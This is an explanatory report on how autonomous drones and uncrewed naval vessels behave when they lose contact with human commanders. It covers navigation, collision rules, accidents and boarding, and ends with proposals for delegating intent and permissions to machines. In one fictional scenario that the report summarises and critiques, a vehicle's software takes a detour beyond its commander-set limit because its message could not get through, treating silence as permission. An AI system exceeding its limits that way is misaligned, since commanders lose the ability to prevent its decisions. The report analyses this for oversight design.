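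Negotiating over tasks needs much less capacity. If each entry in a bundle-algorithm table takes 16 bytes, a table of 20 tasks is 320 bytes and takes about a twentieth of a second to send at 50 kbit/s. A team can therefore keep sharing out tasks over a link too slow to send its supervisor much of what the aircraft have found.

Eight companies took part in the second phase, according to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016). Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew modified RQ-23 Tigershark drones at China Lake, California. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) reports that these flights mainly tested the software's architecture and the equipment for later trials. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

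Harder tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In a three-week series, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft received objectives from a human commander, then lost communications and satellite navigation for long periods. They searched for planned and unexpected targets behind a simulated air defence system and "engaged" them. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft followed the plan's intent without live human direction. The tests went beyond the arrangement in which a supervisor approves each joint action, because nobody could approve the team's response to a target that appeared after contact was lost.

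The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft. The team ran it four times with virtual targets and threats. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact returned to its last programmed mission, but DARPA (2019) reports that aircraft with CODE could share information and adapt together. DARPA judged the demonstration a success, but in its two announcements about the Yuma flights it did not report how many targets the aircraft missed or how often two of them pursued the same one. It also did not describe a team splitting into groups and later rejoining. The flights are good evidence that a team can continue without its supervisor, but weaker evidence that it can cope with a network split.

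The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. The organisers scaled the simulated threats to match, but a radio takes the same time to send a message however fast the aircraft is flying. Two faster aircraft flying apart would have less time to settle an auction before they lost contact.

After DARPA's part ended in 2019, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) took over the CODE software and offered it to the other services. The drone maker General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI) used it in October 2020 to fly an Avenger jet for more than two hours. According to GA-ASI (2020), the software used a mesh radio to coordinate the Avenger and five virtual aircraft as they searched for other aircraft. In September 2022 the company flew an Avenger for close to 30 minutes with an AI pilot that had learned by trial and error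 to chase or avoid other aircraft. GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) credits CODE with helping to connect this pilot to an infrared sensor. These flights show that engineers could reuse the software on a much faster aircraft, but neither company statement mentions a test of lost communications. The Navy has also tried commercial software. NAVAIR (2026) describes a demonstration in which Shield AI's Hivemind flew two target drones.

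### Measuring teams as links fail

Khurshid, Javaid and Saeed (2026), in *A Communication-Centric 6G–LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks*, simulated teams of 5 to 30 vehicles on contested networks. Their proposed system combines 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks, with a large language model that turns sensor data into short messages. With 30 vehicles, it completed 82.9 per cent of missions, compared with 14.2 per cent for a 5G system with conventional AI. Average delay was 29.1 milliseconds, compared with 117.5 milliseconds for the 5G system.

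That comparison changes the network and the software together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The 6G figures are design targets, not measurements from working equipment, and Khurshid and colleagues present their conclusions as trends that need testing on hardware. The language model runs on a server that several vehicles share, so a vehicle that loses its connection to the server also loses the model. The simulation provides little evidence about how a team performs when it has to work in separate groups.

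The short messages could be useful without 6G. Each vehicle sends less than 512 bytes per round, containing the type and position of an object, a confidence score, the context and a recommended action. At CODE's 50 kbit/s, 30 vehicles could each send one message in about 2.5 seconds. But the receiver of such a short report may be unable to spot a mistaken identification. When confidence is low, the design falls back on retransmission, structured summaries or human confirmation, at least two of which need a working link.

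Some teams learn how to cooperate from many simulated missions instead of following a programmed auction. If every message arrived during training, a vehicle's software has never had to act without them, and the bundle algorithm's guarantee does not cover what it does when they stop. Trainers can prepare it by deleting messages at random, but this does not reproduce a partition, which no message can cross however often it is sent. When half of all messages are lost independently, sending each one five times gets it through 97 per cent of the time.

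In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), Madison, Novoseller and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory similarly found that existing methods for planning with limited communication covered only restricted cases. In these cases, vehicles could share only certain predictions, distance alone determined who could communicate, or messages arrived late. They also noted that estimating what teammates will do when links are poor is difficult with or without AI.

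A more informative test would run the same mission with full contact, with random message loss, and with splits of different lengths. It would count missed tasks, duplicated tasks and irreversible mistakes separately. It should also include a team that follows a fixed plan and never communicates. In the example with three boats, such a team scores 58 if all goes well, the same as the team that negotiates. If C sinks before it starts searching, the fixed plan scores 34, while A and B can reach 44 by taking over C's areas. A test in which no vehicle is lost and no new task appears would therefore miss most of the benefit of negotiating.

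## What an uncrewed ship must do out of contact

A team of boats can share tasks only if each boat can look after itself. An aerial drone that loses contact usually has to land within hours, but an uncrewed ship may have to keep going for weeks. Its software has to do the work of a navigator, a lookout and an engineer, respond to the loss of contact, and deal with anyone who climbs aboard.

Most of the public evidence comes from a handful of US vessels. Leidos, a defence contractor, built the prototypes Sea Hunter and Seahawk. A Pentagon programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord began with converted commercial ships that could still carry people. DARPA's Defiant has no accommodation for people. Owners and builders usually publish the distance a ship has sailed autonomously, meaning that software steered it. People may have been watching over a satellite link throughout, ready to take over, so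 these distances do not show how a ship would manage out of contact.

### Fixing position without satellites

A ship that loses satellite navigation can fall back on dead reckoning. Its software estimates the ship's position from the last good position and the speed and heading measured since then. Small errors build up. A compass error of one degree puts the ship about 1.7 nautical miles off its track for every 100 it sails (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), and an unmeasured current of half a knot carries it 12 nautical miles in a day. An inertial navigation system, which measures the ship's accelerations and turns, can detect movement caused by a current, but its own errors also grow with time.

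To remove the accumulated error, the ship needs a fix on something outside itself. It can compare a radar image of the coastline or the depth of the water with a chart, or measure the height of stars above the horizon with a camera. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in a star's height shifts the calculated position by one nautical mile. In mid-ocean there is no coastline, and clouds may hide the stars for days. Radar and echo sounders also transmit, which a ship trying to hide may want to avoid.

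When the satellite signal returns, the software has to check whether it is genuine. A simple test is to accept the new position only if it lies within the likely error of the dead reckoning. That error grows the longer the ship goes without a fix, which makes spoofing harder to detect. If the error has reached 12 nautical miles, the test rejects a false position 40 miles from the dead-reckoned one but accepts a false position 8 miles from it.

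Leidos (2026) says that Seahawk has followed waypoints, the preset positions along its route, without GPS and then resumed using GPS while staying on track. The company does not give the length of the test or the size of the navigation error. The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS* describes a drone that landed on a pitching ship using only cameras, motion sensors and software. That drone had the ship in view, but a vessel in open ocean may have nothing in sight to navigate by. An error of several miles may be harmless in open ocean, but near a coast it could put the ship on a reef or in another country's waters.

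### Avoiding other vessels

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which date from 1972, apply to every vessel on the high seas. They require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. An uncrewed ship has to use cameras, microphones, radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. Its software then works through these steps:

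1. It combines the sensor reports into a track for each nearby vessel.
2. It calculates how close each vessel will come, and when.
3. It works out which rule applies. Two vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). An overtaking vessel keeps clear. When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way.
4. If it has to give way, it turns or slows early, and by enough for the other crew to notice.
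5. It keeps checking until the other vessel is well clear.

For the second step, let r be the other vessel's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. The time t until they are closest and the distance d between them at that moment are:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another vessel, 5 nautical miles to the east and 5 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. Then r is (5, 5), v is (−10, −10), t is half an hour and d is zero, so the two will collide. The other vessel is to starboard, so the uncrewed ship has to give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, it passes behind the other vessel, 1.8 nautical miles away at the closest point. If it waits 20 minutes before making the same turn, that distance is only 0.6 nautical miles.

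The geometry of avoiding a collision is easier to program than the judgement involved. The rules require action "in ample time" and in line with good seamanship, but give no distances. A vessel with right of way must at first hold its course, but must act if the other vessel doesn't give way in time. The rules for crossing and overtaking deal with two vessels at a time, while a busy strait may hold dozens. A small wooden fishing boat may barely show on radar and carry no AIS, and an enemy can broadcast false AIS reports. Officers also settle doubtful cases by calling each other on the radio, and an uncrewed ship may not answer.

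A ship that switches off its radar to avoid detection has to rely on cameras, which are of little use in fog. In fog, it can slow down, or turn the radar on and risk being found. On a crewed warship the captain makes that choice at the time, but for an uncrewed ship out of contact someone has to make it before departure.

Leidos says that Seahawk complies with the collision rules and steers around restricted areas, and that the company's vessels and software have logged 14,000 hours of "safe" autonomous operation over more than 200,000 nautical miles. It does not define "safe" or report how many other ships they encountered or how often a person stepped in. Even if there were no collisions, 14,000 hours would be too few to show that the collision rate is low. By a standard statistical rule, if no events occur in n hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n per hour, at 95 per cent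 confidence. For 14,000 hours, that upper limit is nearly two collisions per ship in a year of continuous sailing, though the true rate is probably far lower.

### The accidents off California

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from its competitor BlackSea Technologies. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and TRT World carried its report.

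A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the towed vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents stemmed from software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. Two other people said that after the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the Reuters account does not establish that the company's software caused either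 accident. Four people said the Navy had also put the office that buys its uncrewed vessels under review.

No enemy was jamming these boats, and people were close enough to intervene. The reported communication failure was within the control system, so a stronger radio link to headquarters would not have helped. Designers can guard against such faults with simple rules in the boat's controls, such as cutting the engine if commands stop making sense and locking it off while the boat is under tow. But the collision also shows that stopping is not always safe, because a stopped boat becomes an obstacle to the boats behind it.

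### Running machinery without a crew

On a crewed ship, engineers change filters, tighten leaking joints and restart equipment that has tripped. An uncrewed ship has to run without this maintenance or carry enough spare equipment to survive failures. Software can monitor temperatures, pressures and vibration, slow an overheating engine and switch to a second generator, but it can't replace a cracked pipe. Duplicate engines also give less protection if both draw on the same contaminated fuel.

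The Navy once cut crews on its ships and relied on automated systems instead, according to *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. When those systems did not work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply and the Navy eventually put more sailors back aboard.

A law of December 2025 requires the propulsion and electrical systems of medium and large uncrewed vessels to run for 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Navy may not accept a vessel until its design has met this requirement in a test, which can take place on land.

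Thirty days is a demanding target, but a single pass proves less than it appears to. If breakdowns occur at random, on average once every M hours, the chance of running for 720 hours without one is:

e^(−720 / M)

A design that breaks down once a month on average (M = 720 hours) would still pass 37 per cent of the time. A design needs an M of about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months, to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month. Several passes by different ships would therefore be much more convincing than one.

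The same law bars the Navy from ordering the first version of its next large vessel, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, until it certifies that the design omits the support systems a crew needs. Omitting them saves space and money, but makes it harder to send a few engineers on early voyages, which is how a navy would normally learn what breaks.

DARPA built Defiant to test a ship designed to operate without a crew. It is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 tonnes unloaded. Greg Avicola, the programme manager, has said that reliability becomes the hardest problem once nobody is aboard. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, lists a goal of up to a year at sea without human intervention. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) puts the figure at 90 days.

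Defiant is still some way from either. It left for the open ocean on 4 September 2025, several months later than planned, and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, then another 1,000 by the end of the month. It spent the winter in Long Beach for engineering changes to make it more reliable, and returned to the water in February 2026. In late March it was in acceptance trials for improved navigation, perception and machinery software. In November the electrical company Arc announced that it would supply a new power system that can isolate faults and restart remotely, which previously needed a technician. These are normal steps for a prototype, but its longest voyage with a published duration is five days.

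Fuel limits endurance too. In a December 2024 test, the Overlord ship Mariner passed a refuelling probe to its sister ship Ranger. The people aboard Ranger only observed, according to DARPA's *Automated Fueling-At-Sea Test Completed for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program* (2024). Defiant repeated the operation in September 2025 with nobody aboard, taking on water instead of fuel. Navy photographs described in Barrett's *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (2026) show the destroyer USS Chafee refuelling Seahawk in 2026. All these methods need people on the ship that supplies the fuel. The two ships also have to find each other, so if the uncrewed one is out of contact, planners must set a time and place in advance.

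### Choosing what to do when the link fails

A ship's lost-link behaviour depends first on how long it must be out of contact before it treats the link as lost. If the limit is a few minutes, the ship will abandon its task whenever rain or a wave blocks the antenna, but with a limit of two days it may spend that long on a task that headquarters has tried to cancel. Once the limit passes, the software has four basic options.

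| Behaviour | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task is harmless and still useful without new orders | The ship carries on after the situation has changed |
| Wait | The fault is probably brief and there is room to drift or circle | The ship is an obstacle and an easy target |
| Return | The task needs a person, and a friendly port is in reach | An enemy can end the mission by jamming alone, or follow the ship home |
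| Disable itself | Capture is likely and would be worse than losing the ship | A false alarm destroys a working ship or leaves a drifting hulk |

An uncrewed ship that loses contact cannot easily wait in place. It can anchor only in fairly shallow water, and a ship drifting at one knot moves 24 nautical miles a day. The Navy's boats sat idle during the 2025 Starlink failure, which was reasonable in peacetime and close to home but would be a poor response within range of enemy missiles.

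Fuel limits how long the ship can wait. If it has fuel for 20 days, is 8 days from port and keeps a 3-day reserve, it can wait for 9 days before it has to turn back. The software has to recalculate this as the weather changes, and to do so it needs to know the ship's position fairly accurately. The ship also has to approach a friendly port without being able to announce itself, so planners may want to give it a particular route and arrival time.

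The four behaviours can be used in sequence. A survey ship might continue for six hours, go to a meeting point, wait there for a day and then head for port. Disabling the ship should require stronger evidence than jamming or silence, such as signs that someone has boarded it.

Leidos says that Seahawk can switch to another communications path when one fails. This postpones the loss of contact, but the company does not say what the ship does when every path has failed. Some other designs rely on contact in ordinary operation. Paul Lwin, head of the boat maker HavocAI, told Defense News that its vessels, which can also use Starlink, are "always talking to each other" to work out how to carry out a task. Such boats may need few human instructions but still depend heavily on their communications links.

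### Dealing with boarders

Foreign navies have already taken US uncrewed craft. On 15 December 2016, the crew of the survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to recover two underwater gliders some 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese naval vessel launched a small boat and took one. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for it back, without success. China returned the glider five days later, after a diplomatic protest. The Pentagon said it was a commercially available model gathering unclassified ocean data, worth about $150,000.

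In late August 2022, a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing a US Navy Saildrone Explorer in the Persian Gulf. The Saildrone is a 7-metre wind-powered craft that carries cameras and other sensors. A US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived, and the Iranians released the Saildrone after about four hours. Days later, the crew of an Iranian warship lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea and kept them overnight before releasing them to two US destroyers. The Navy said the cameras on those two Saildrones were missing.

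Seizing a small craft with nobody aboard is therefore easy and apparently carries less risk of a violent response than seizing a crewed one. The United States recovered all the craft because its forces saw what was happening or arrived quickly. None of the captured craft was out of contact. If one had been, the Navy would have heard nothing, and that silence could also have meant jamming, a breakdown or a sinking. The captured craft were also cheap and unarmed. An opponent would have more reason to take and keep a large ship carrying missiles or secret equipment.

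An uncrewed ship can make its capture harder. Cameras, hatch sensors and an unexplained pull on the hull can alert its software to boarders or a tow. It can speed up and turn away, lock its compartments, stop its engines and erase its keys and data. Speed is of limited use, since DARPA has pushed Defiant only to nearly 20 knots and many patrol boats are faster. Defiant has no bridge from which boarders could steer, but they could still tow it. DARPA lists resistance to tampering as one of the programme's aims but does not describe a test of it.

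The software also has to allow for harmless boarders, such as shipwrecked sailors, curious fishermen or the Navy's own mechanics, because a sudden burst of speed could kill them. Arming the ship against boarders would make it more dangerous to mistake these people for attackers, and would bring the ship under the rules for weapons.

### The US ships' voyages

The longest published voyages show steady progress in steering by software. They say much less about isolation.

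| Ship and year | Voyage | Distance (nautical miles) | People involved, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter, 2018 | San Diego to Pearl Harbor | About 2,100 | Crew from an escort boarded briefly |
| Ranger, 2020 | Gulf Coast to California | About 4,700, 97% under software | Sailors in a control centre ashore |
| Nomad, 2021 | Gulf Coast to California | 4,421, 98% under software | Not given in detail |
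| Defiant, 2025 | Port Angeles to Port Hueneme | More than 1,100 | No accommodation aboard |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | Pearl Harbor to San Diego | More than 2,000 | Not given |

A US Naval Institute (USNI) News photograph shows Sea Hunter arriving at Pearl Harbor on 31 October 2018. The ship's builder said after the round trip that people from an escort vessel had boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. That was sensible for a prototype, but it means engineers were aboard for parts of the voyage.

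Percentages of distance slightly overstate the software's ability. The three per cent of Ranger's 4,700 miles not sailed autonomously is about 140 miles, which may include the harbours and the Panama Canal, where steering is hardest. Defiant's voyages were shorter, but it entered harbour and docked several times under its own control in 2025, which is useful evidence of how software handles harbours.

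In 2023 Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific for an exercise, returning in January 2024. The Navy put their combined distance at more than 46,000 nautical miles over about five months. Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs* has a photograph of Ranger and Mariner manoeuvring together in the Pacific that September. The deployment showed that vessels of this size can operate across an ocean with port visits and support. As with the voyages in the table, the Navy did not publish how long any ship spent out of contact, or whether any ship had to make decisions its operators could not have changed.

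The Navy took the technology into regular service in 2026, when it sent the uncrewed vessel Seahawk with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. It was the first such deployment for an uncrewed vessel too large to carry aboard another ship. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* says the carrier left San Diego on 8 October. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, a Bloomberg report, says it left in late September for the Middle East. Leidos says that Seahawk works within the group's communications and command system. The deployment may teach the Navy a good deal about how crews and uncrewed ships work together, but it is not designed to show how Seahawk performs alone, because crewed warships are nearby.

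### Combat in 2026 and the Ukrainian comparison

US forces first used uncrewed surface vessels in combat on 12 and 13 July 2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that three of Saronic's Corsair boats attacked a submarine and ship-maintenance site at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base and struck a midget submarine hanging beside the pier. A month earlier, a Corsair had found and recovered two US Army helicopter crew from the Gulf of Oman. During the Rim of the Pacific exercise that summer, the Navy carried out its first live-fire strike with a BlackSea boat, against a decommissioned ship.

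ExecutiveGov does not report whether operators were steering the boats or in contact with them. The missions were also far less demanding than a long patrol. A Corsair is 24 feet (7 metres) long and has a range of about 1,000 nautical miles. A boat on a one-way attack needs its engine to run for only hours or days, does not have to return, and will probably destroy itself before anyone can board it. A submarine beside a pier is also much easier to find than a ship at sea. Although the strike is good evidence that uncrewed boats are useful weapons, it does little to show that an uncrewed ship can operate unaided for a month.

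Ukraine's record is similarly limited, because it shows the value of cheap boats with a working communications link in a fairly small sea. The boats cost close to $250,000 each and have done so much damage that Reuters describes Russia's Black Sea Fleet as effectively neutralised. But they are mostly remotely controlled. A pilot watches for other vessels, recognises the target and adjusts when the plan goes wrong, so the boat's software can be simple. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

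### Crossing the Pacific

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, raised this difference at a conference in Venice in October 2026. According to Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, he accepted that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, but challenged his audience to try it "across 5,000nmi of Pacific". (Who takes over when the controlling ship sinks, the question in the article's title, is a separate problem of command.)

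At the average speed of Defiant's first ocean voyage, 5,000 nautical miles would take about 23 days. A ship that breaks down once a month on average would have slightly less than an even chance of arriving without a failure, and it would then have to start its mission. The 2023 deployment partly answers Caudle, because four ships crossed, but it does not show that they could have crossed without ports, maintenance or supervision on the way. The Navy could avoid much of the problem by basing vessels in Japan or Guam, or by carrying smaller boats across on larger ships, though an enemy could then attack the bases or the ships carrying the boats.

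Auditors have doubted whether the Navy is learning enough from its prototypes. In 2022 GAO found that the Navy had no measurable criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready for the next stage. Of about $1.9 billion spent on uncrewed maritime systems since 2015, the Navy had requested only $293 million for the software and digital systems needed to operate them. Officials told GAO that software was harder to win support for than a vessel people could see. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified report, concluded that decades of research had led to few successful purchasing programmes. It noted that the Navy had since reorganised how it buys these systems, which may help.

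The Navy's plans are ahead of the published tests. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports that the Navy aims to field 36 medium uncrewed vessels by the end of September 2027. Seven companies had qualified for trials at sea by mid-2026. Because the 720-hour test covers only machinery and can take place on land, the Navy could legally accept a vessel that has never spent a month at sea by itself.

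## Orders and permissions set before contact is lost

When an uncrewed ship loses contact with headquarters, it has only the instructions it received before departure, while a captain can still work out what headquarters would want. Armies have long written orders for people who may be out of reach when the plan goes wrong, and some writers want to adapt these orders to let machines use more initiative when a link fails. Others argue that a machine should lose permissions when its link or sensors deteriorate, and regain them slowly.

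### Mission command among people

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, traces mission command to the Prussian army of Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857. Under this system, a commander gave subordinates a goal, resources and a time limit, and let them choose the method. Officers had to respond to the situation in front of them, even if this meant departing from earlier instructions. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 applied the idea to slow communications. If the situation might change before an order arrived, the sender was to avoid detail, stress the objective and leave the means open.

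A US commander's intent today can include the purpose of an operation, its key tasks and its end state, or the conditions that should exist when it ends. It should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders deliver it in person if they can, so that subordinates can ask questions. In April 1864 General Grant described to General Sherman the work he wanted done and left him "free to execute it in your own way", but also asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply, six days later, let Grant check that Sherman had understood him.

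A short order works because the people who receive it can fill in what it leaves out. They have trained together, learned the same doctrine, and can judge whether a task still serves its purpose. They also know they will have to answer for what they do. The manual states that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and that subordinates remain accountable to their commanders for how they use that authority.

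Armies do not always delegate decisions well, even to people. While the Army was revising its doctrine manual, General Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. For some, practice differed greatly from doctrine.

### What a machine can share, judge and answer for

Shared training is the easiest of these for a machine to imitate. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, recall that Moltke developed officers who could predict each other's actions without communicating. Software could make these predictions more exactly, since two boats running the same program on the same data can be made to choose the same plan.

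McDowell and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, illustrate the idea with a fictional officer whose unit is attacked while the enemy jams its communications. Her planning software ranks the possible responses and estimates which ones other units' software will also rank highly. But a battalion far to the west has different sensor data, so its software probably won't suggest the plan with the best results, and another officer has to get a message through to it. Identical software therefore helps units coordinate only while their inputs are similar, and those inputs diverge as the units move apart. People's understanding diverges in the same way, which is why the US Army manual calls shared understanding perishable.

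Judgement about the purpose of an order is harder to program. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to watch a bay and report any landing ships that leave it. If she sees troops already coming ashore on the next beach, she will report them, because she knows her orders are meant to give the fleet warning of an invasion. An uncrewed boat programmed to report ships leaving the bay may not report the landing. AI that interprets ordinary language could handle some cases that nobody listed, but once contact is lost, no commander can check its interpretation.

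In a 2020 paper published by the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker observed that mission command was designed entirely for people. Machines, he wrote, have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. Soldiers may still credit them with such qualities. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes the software favour familiar data. The soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty, and may then trust the vehicle with tasks it cannot do.

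A machine cannot be answerable for a decision because it has no career, conscience or freedom to lose, though it can keep a record of its inputs and actions to help investigators. Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system. That is true of formal responsibility, but formal responsibility does not replace the effect that expecting to answer for a decision has on the person making it.

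### Turning intent into instructions

Corbett (2025), in *Commander’s Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, proposes to start with the key tasks, because they are the easiest part of intent to translate. In his fictional example, a ground unit launches small drones to look for enemy weapons, and jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. Each drone then reverts to tasks that the unit loaded before launch:

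1. It flies to a list of areas in order.
2. It compares its camera images with a ranked list of targets.
3. If it finds a match, it estimates the target's coordinates, without satellite navigation if necessary.
4. It flies back to where it lost contact, and on towards its operator until the link returns.
5. It reports the target and receives new tasks.

The drone in this example does not attack anything, although Corbett notes that other units probably would, using its coordinates. He writes that the necessary technologies exist but no single military system combines them. Researchers have used language software to extract tasks from written intent, but little of that work has focused on the military.

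The example also shows how much of mission command happens before launch. In Army doctrine, key tasks are for the whole force, not a particular unit, so a platoon leader who reads that the force must control a river crossing has to work out what her platoon should contribute. Corbett's drones can act without further orders, but a person has already turned the intent into a list of places for them to search.

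For the boat watching the bay, the instructions might look like this:

| Element | Instruction | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Report landing ships that leave the bay | Troops land from fishing boats |
| Area | Stay inside a box of 10 by 20 kilometres | The boat's estimate of its position may be 3 kilometres out |
| Time limit | Leave for home at 06:00 | A landing ship appears at 05:58 |
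| Forbidden acts | No transmissions except sighting reports | The crew of a sinking ship needs help |
| Conditions for stopping | Go home if fuel falls below 40 per cent or both cameras fail | One camera fails and the other is dirty |

Planners can add a rule for each case the existing rules don't cover, but every new rule can conflict with another, so they also have to decide which rule takes priority.

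Some instructions are limits, and others are preferences. McDowell and colleagues give examples of both. An order to stay 800 to 1,000 metres above mountains rules out every plan that breaks it, while an order to avoid trees "when possible" only makes some plans less attractive. To apply a preference, the software needs to know how much it matters. One way to compare routes is to give each a cost and pick the lowest:

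cost = minutes + w × probability of detection

The weight w is the number of extra minutes worth spending to reduce the chance of detection from 100 per cent to zero. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes with a 30 per cent chance of detection, and another takes 25 minutes with a 10 per cent chance. The slower route is better if w is more than 25. An order to put concealment before speed suggests that w should be high but does not give a number. If the software treats the order as an absolute priority, it will choose a 60-minute route with a 9 per cent chance of detection over the 25-minute route, adding 35 minutes to reduce the risk by one percentage point. A human driver with a wounded passenger would understand that the commander did not intend such a long delay for so small a reduction in risk.

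### More freedom in a radio dead zone

Hepworth and colleagues argue against "meaningful human control", which they define as a person directly overseeing a machine and being able to intervene. They say constant supervision needs a link the enemy can attack, gives up much of the machine's speed, and does not match how armies delegate to people. Under their alternative, "meaningful human command", a commander gives a machine intent and limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them.

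In their story, an uncrewed ground vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to surgery after enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the main points back to him, as a human subordinate would.

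On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only acceptable detour adds 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but a radio dead zone stops it getting through. The software relaxes the limit instead of waiting, and the vehicle takes the detour. The commander hears partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

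Nobody has demonstrated any of this with a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues say plainly that the story and the vehicle's abilities are fictional. They nevertheless use the story to revise Bunker's assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
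| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The revised answers describe what such a machine would need to do, but they don't show that one can do it, because the writers of a story decide whether the software interprets its orders correctly. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a real vehicle would need the intent, limits and possible actions in a form its software can process. They also write that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined what it would mean for the machine.

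The detour is easy to defend because the vehicle is not attacking anyone, waiting could kill the soldier, and the extra delay is small. The way the vehicle gets permission is harder to defend. The commander asked it to notify him but did not say what to do if it couldn't, and the software treated the missing instruction as permission. His later approval shows that he agreed, but by then he could not have prevented the decision. If losing contact always loosened a machine's limits, an enemy could also exploit the rule, for example by felling a tree across the safe track and jamming the radio to send the vehicle down another.

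A more careful order would cover the missing case. It might allow the vehicle to add up to 5 per cent without requesting permission, and up to 15 per cent if it has requested permission and received no answer for two minutes. If it needed to add more than 15 per cent, it would return to the medic. The vehicle would still gain freedom in the dead zone, but within a limit the commander had set beforehand.

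### Fewer permissions when the evidence gets worse

Oktenli (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes the opposite rule, starting with the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target. If the munition loses its radio link, its satellite navigation or a clear view, its software should withdraw the permissions that depended on them. Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without new human input. He distinguishes this from legal authority, which belongs only to commanders and operators.

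Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens next. The link may flicker back, or smoke may clear for a few seconds. If the software restores permission at the first good reading, the weapon may attack during a brief improvement that the enemy has arranged. When readings hover around a threshold, permission may also switch on and off repeatedly, which he calls permission flapping. His rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". He divides it into four parts:

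1. **Evidence for each action.** Designers state what must be true before the machine may navigate, transmit, track a target, recommend an attack or carry one out. The conditions might include a recent position fix, agreement between different sensors and no protected site nearby.
2. **Separate rules for losing and regaining permission.** A failed mandatory condition removes the permission at once. To restore it, the machine needs good evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these.
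3. **Permission tied to its evidence.** If the target track, navigation data or software version changes before the machine acts, the old permission lapses. A boat that loses a ship behind an island cannot use its earlier permission against whatever ship comes out on the other side.
4. **Attacks on the recovery rule in testing.** Testers jam and spoof the machine while recording its permissions, to see whether any of them return too early or switch back and forth.

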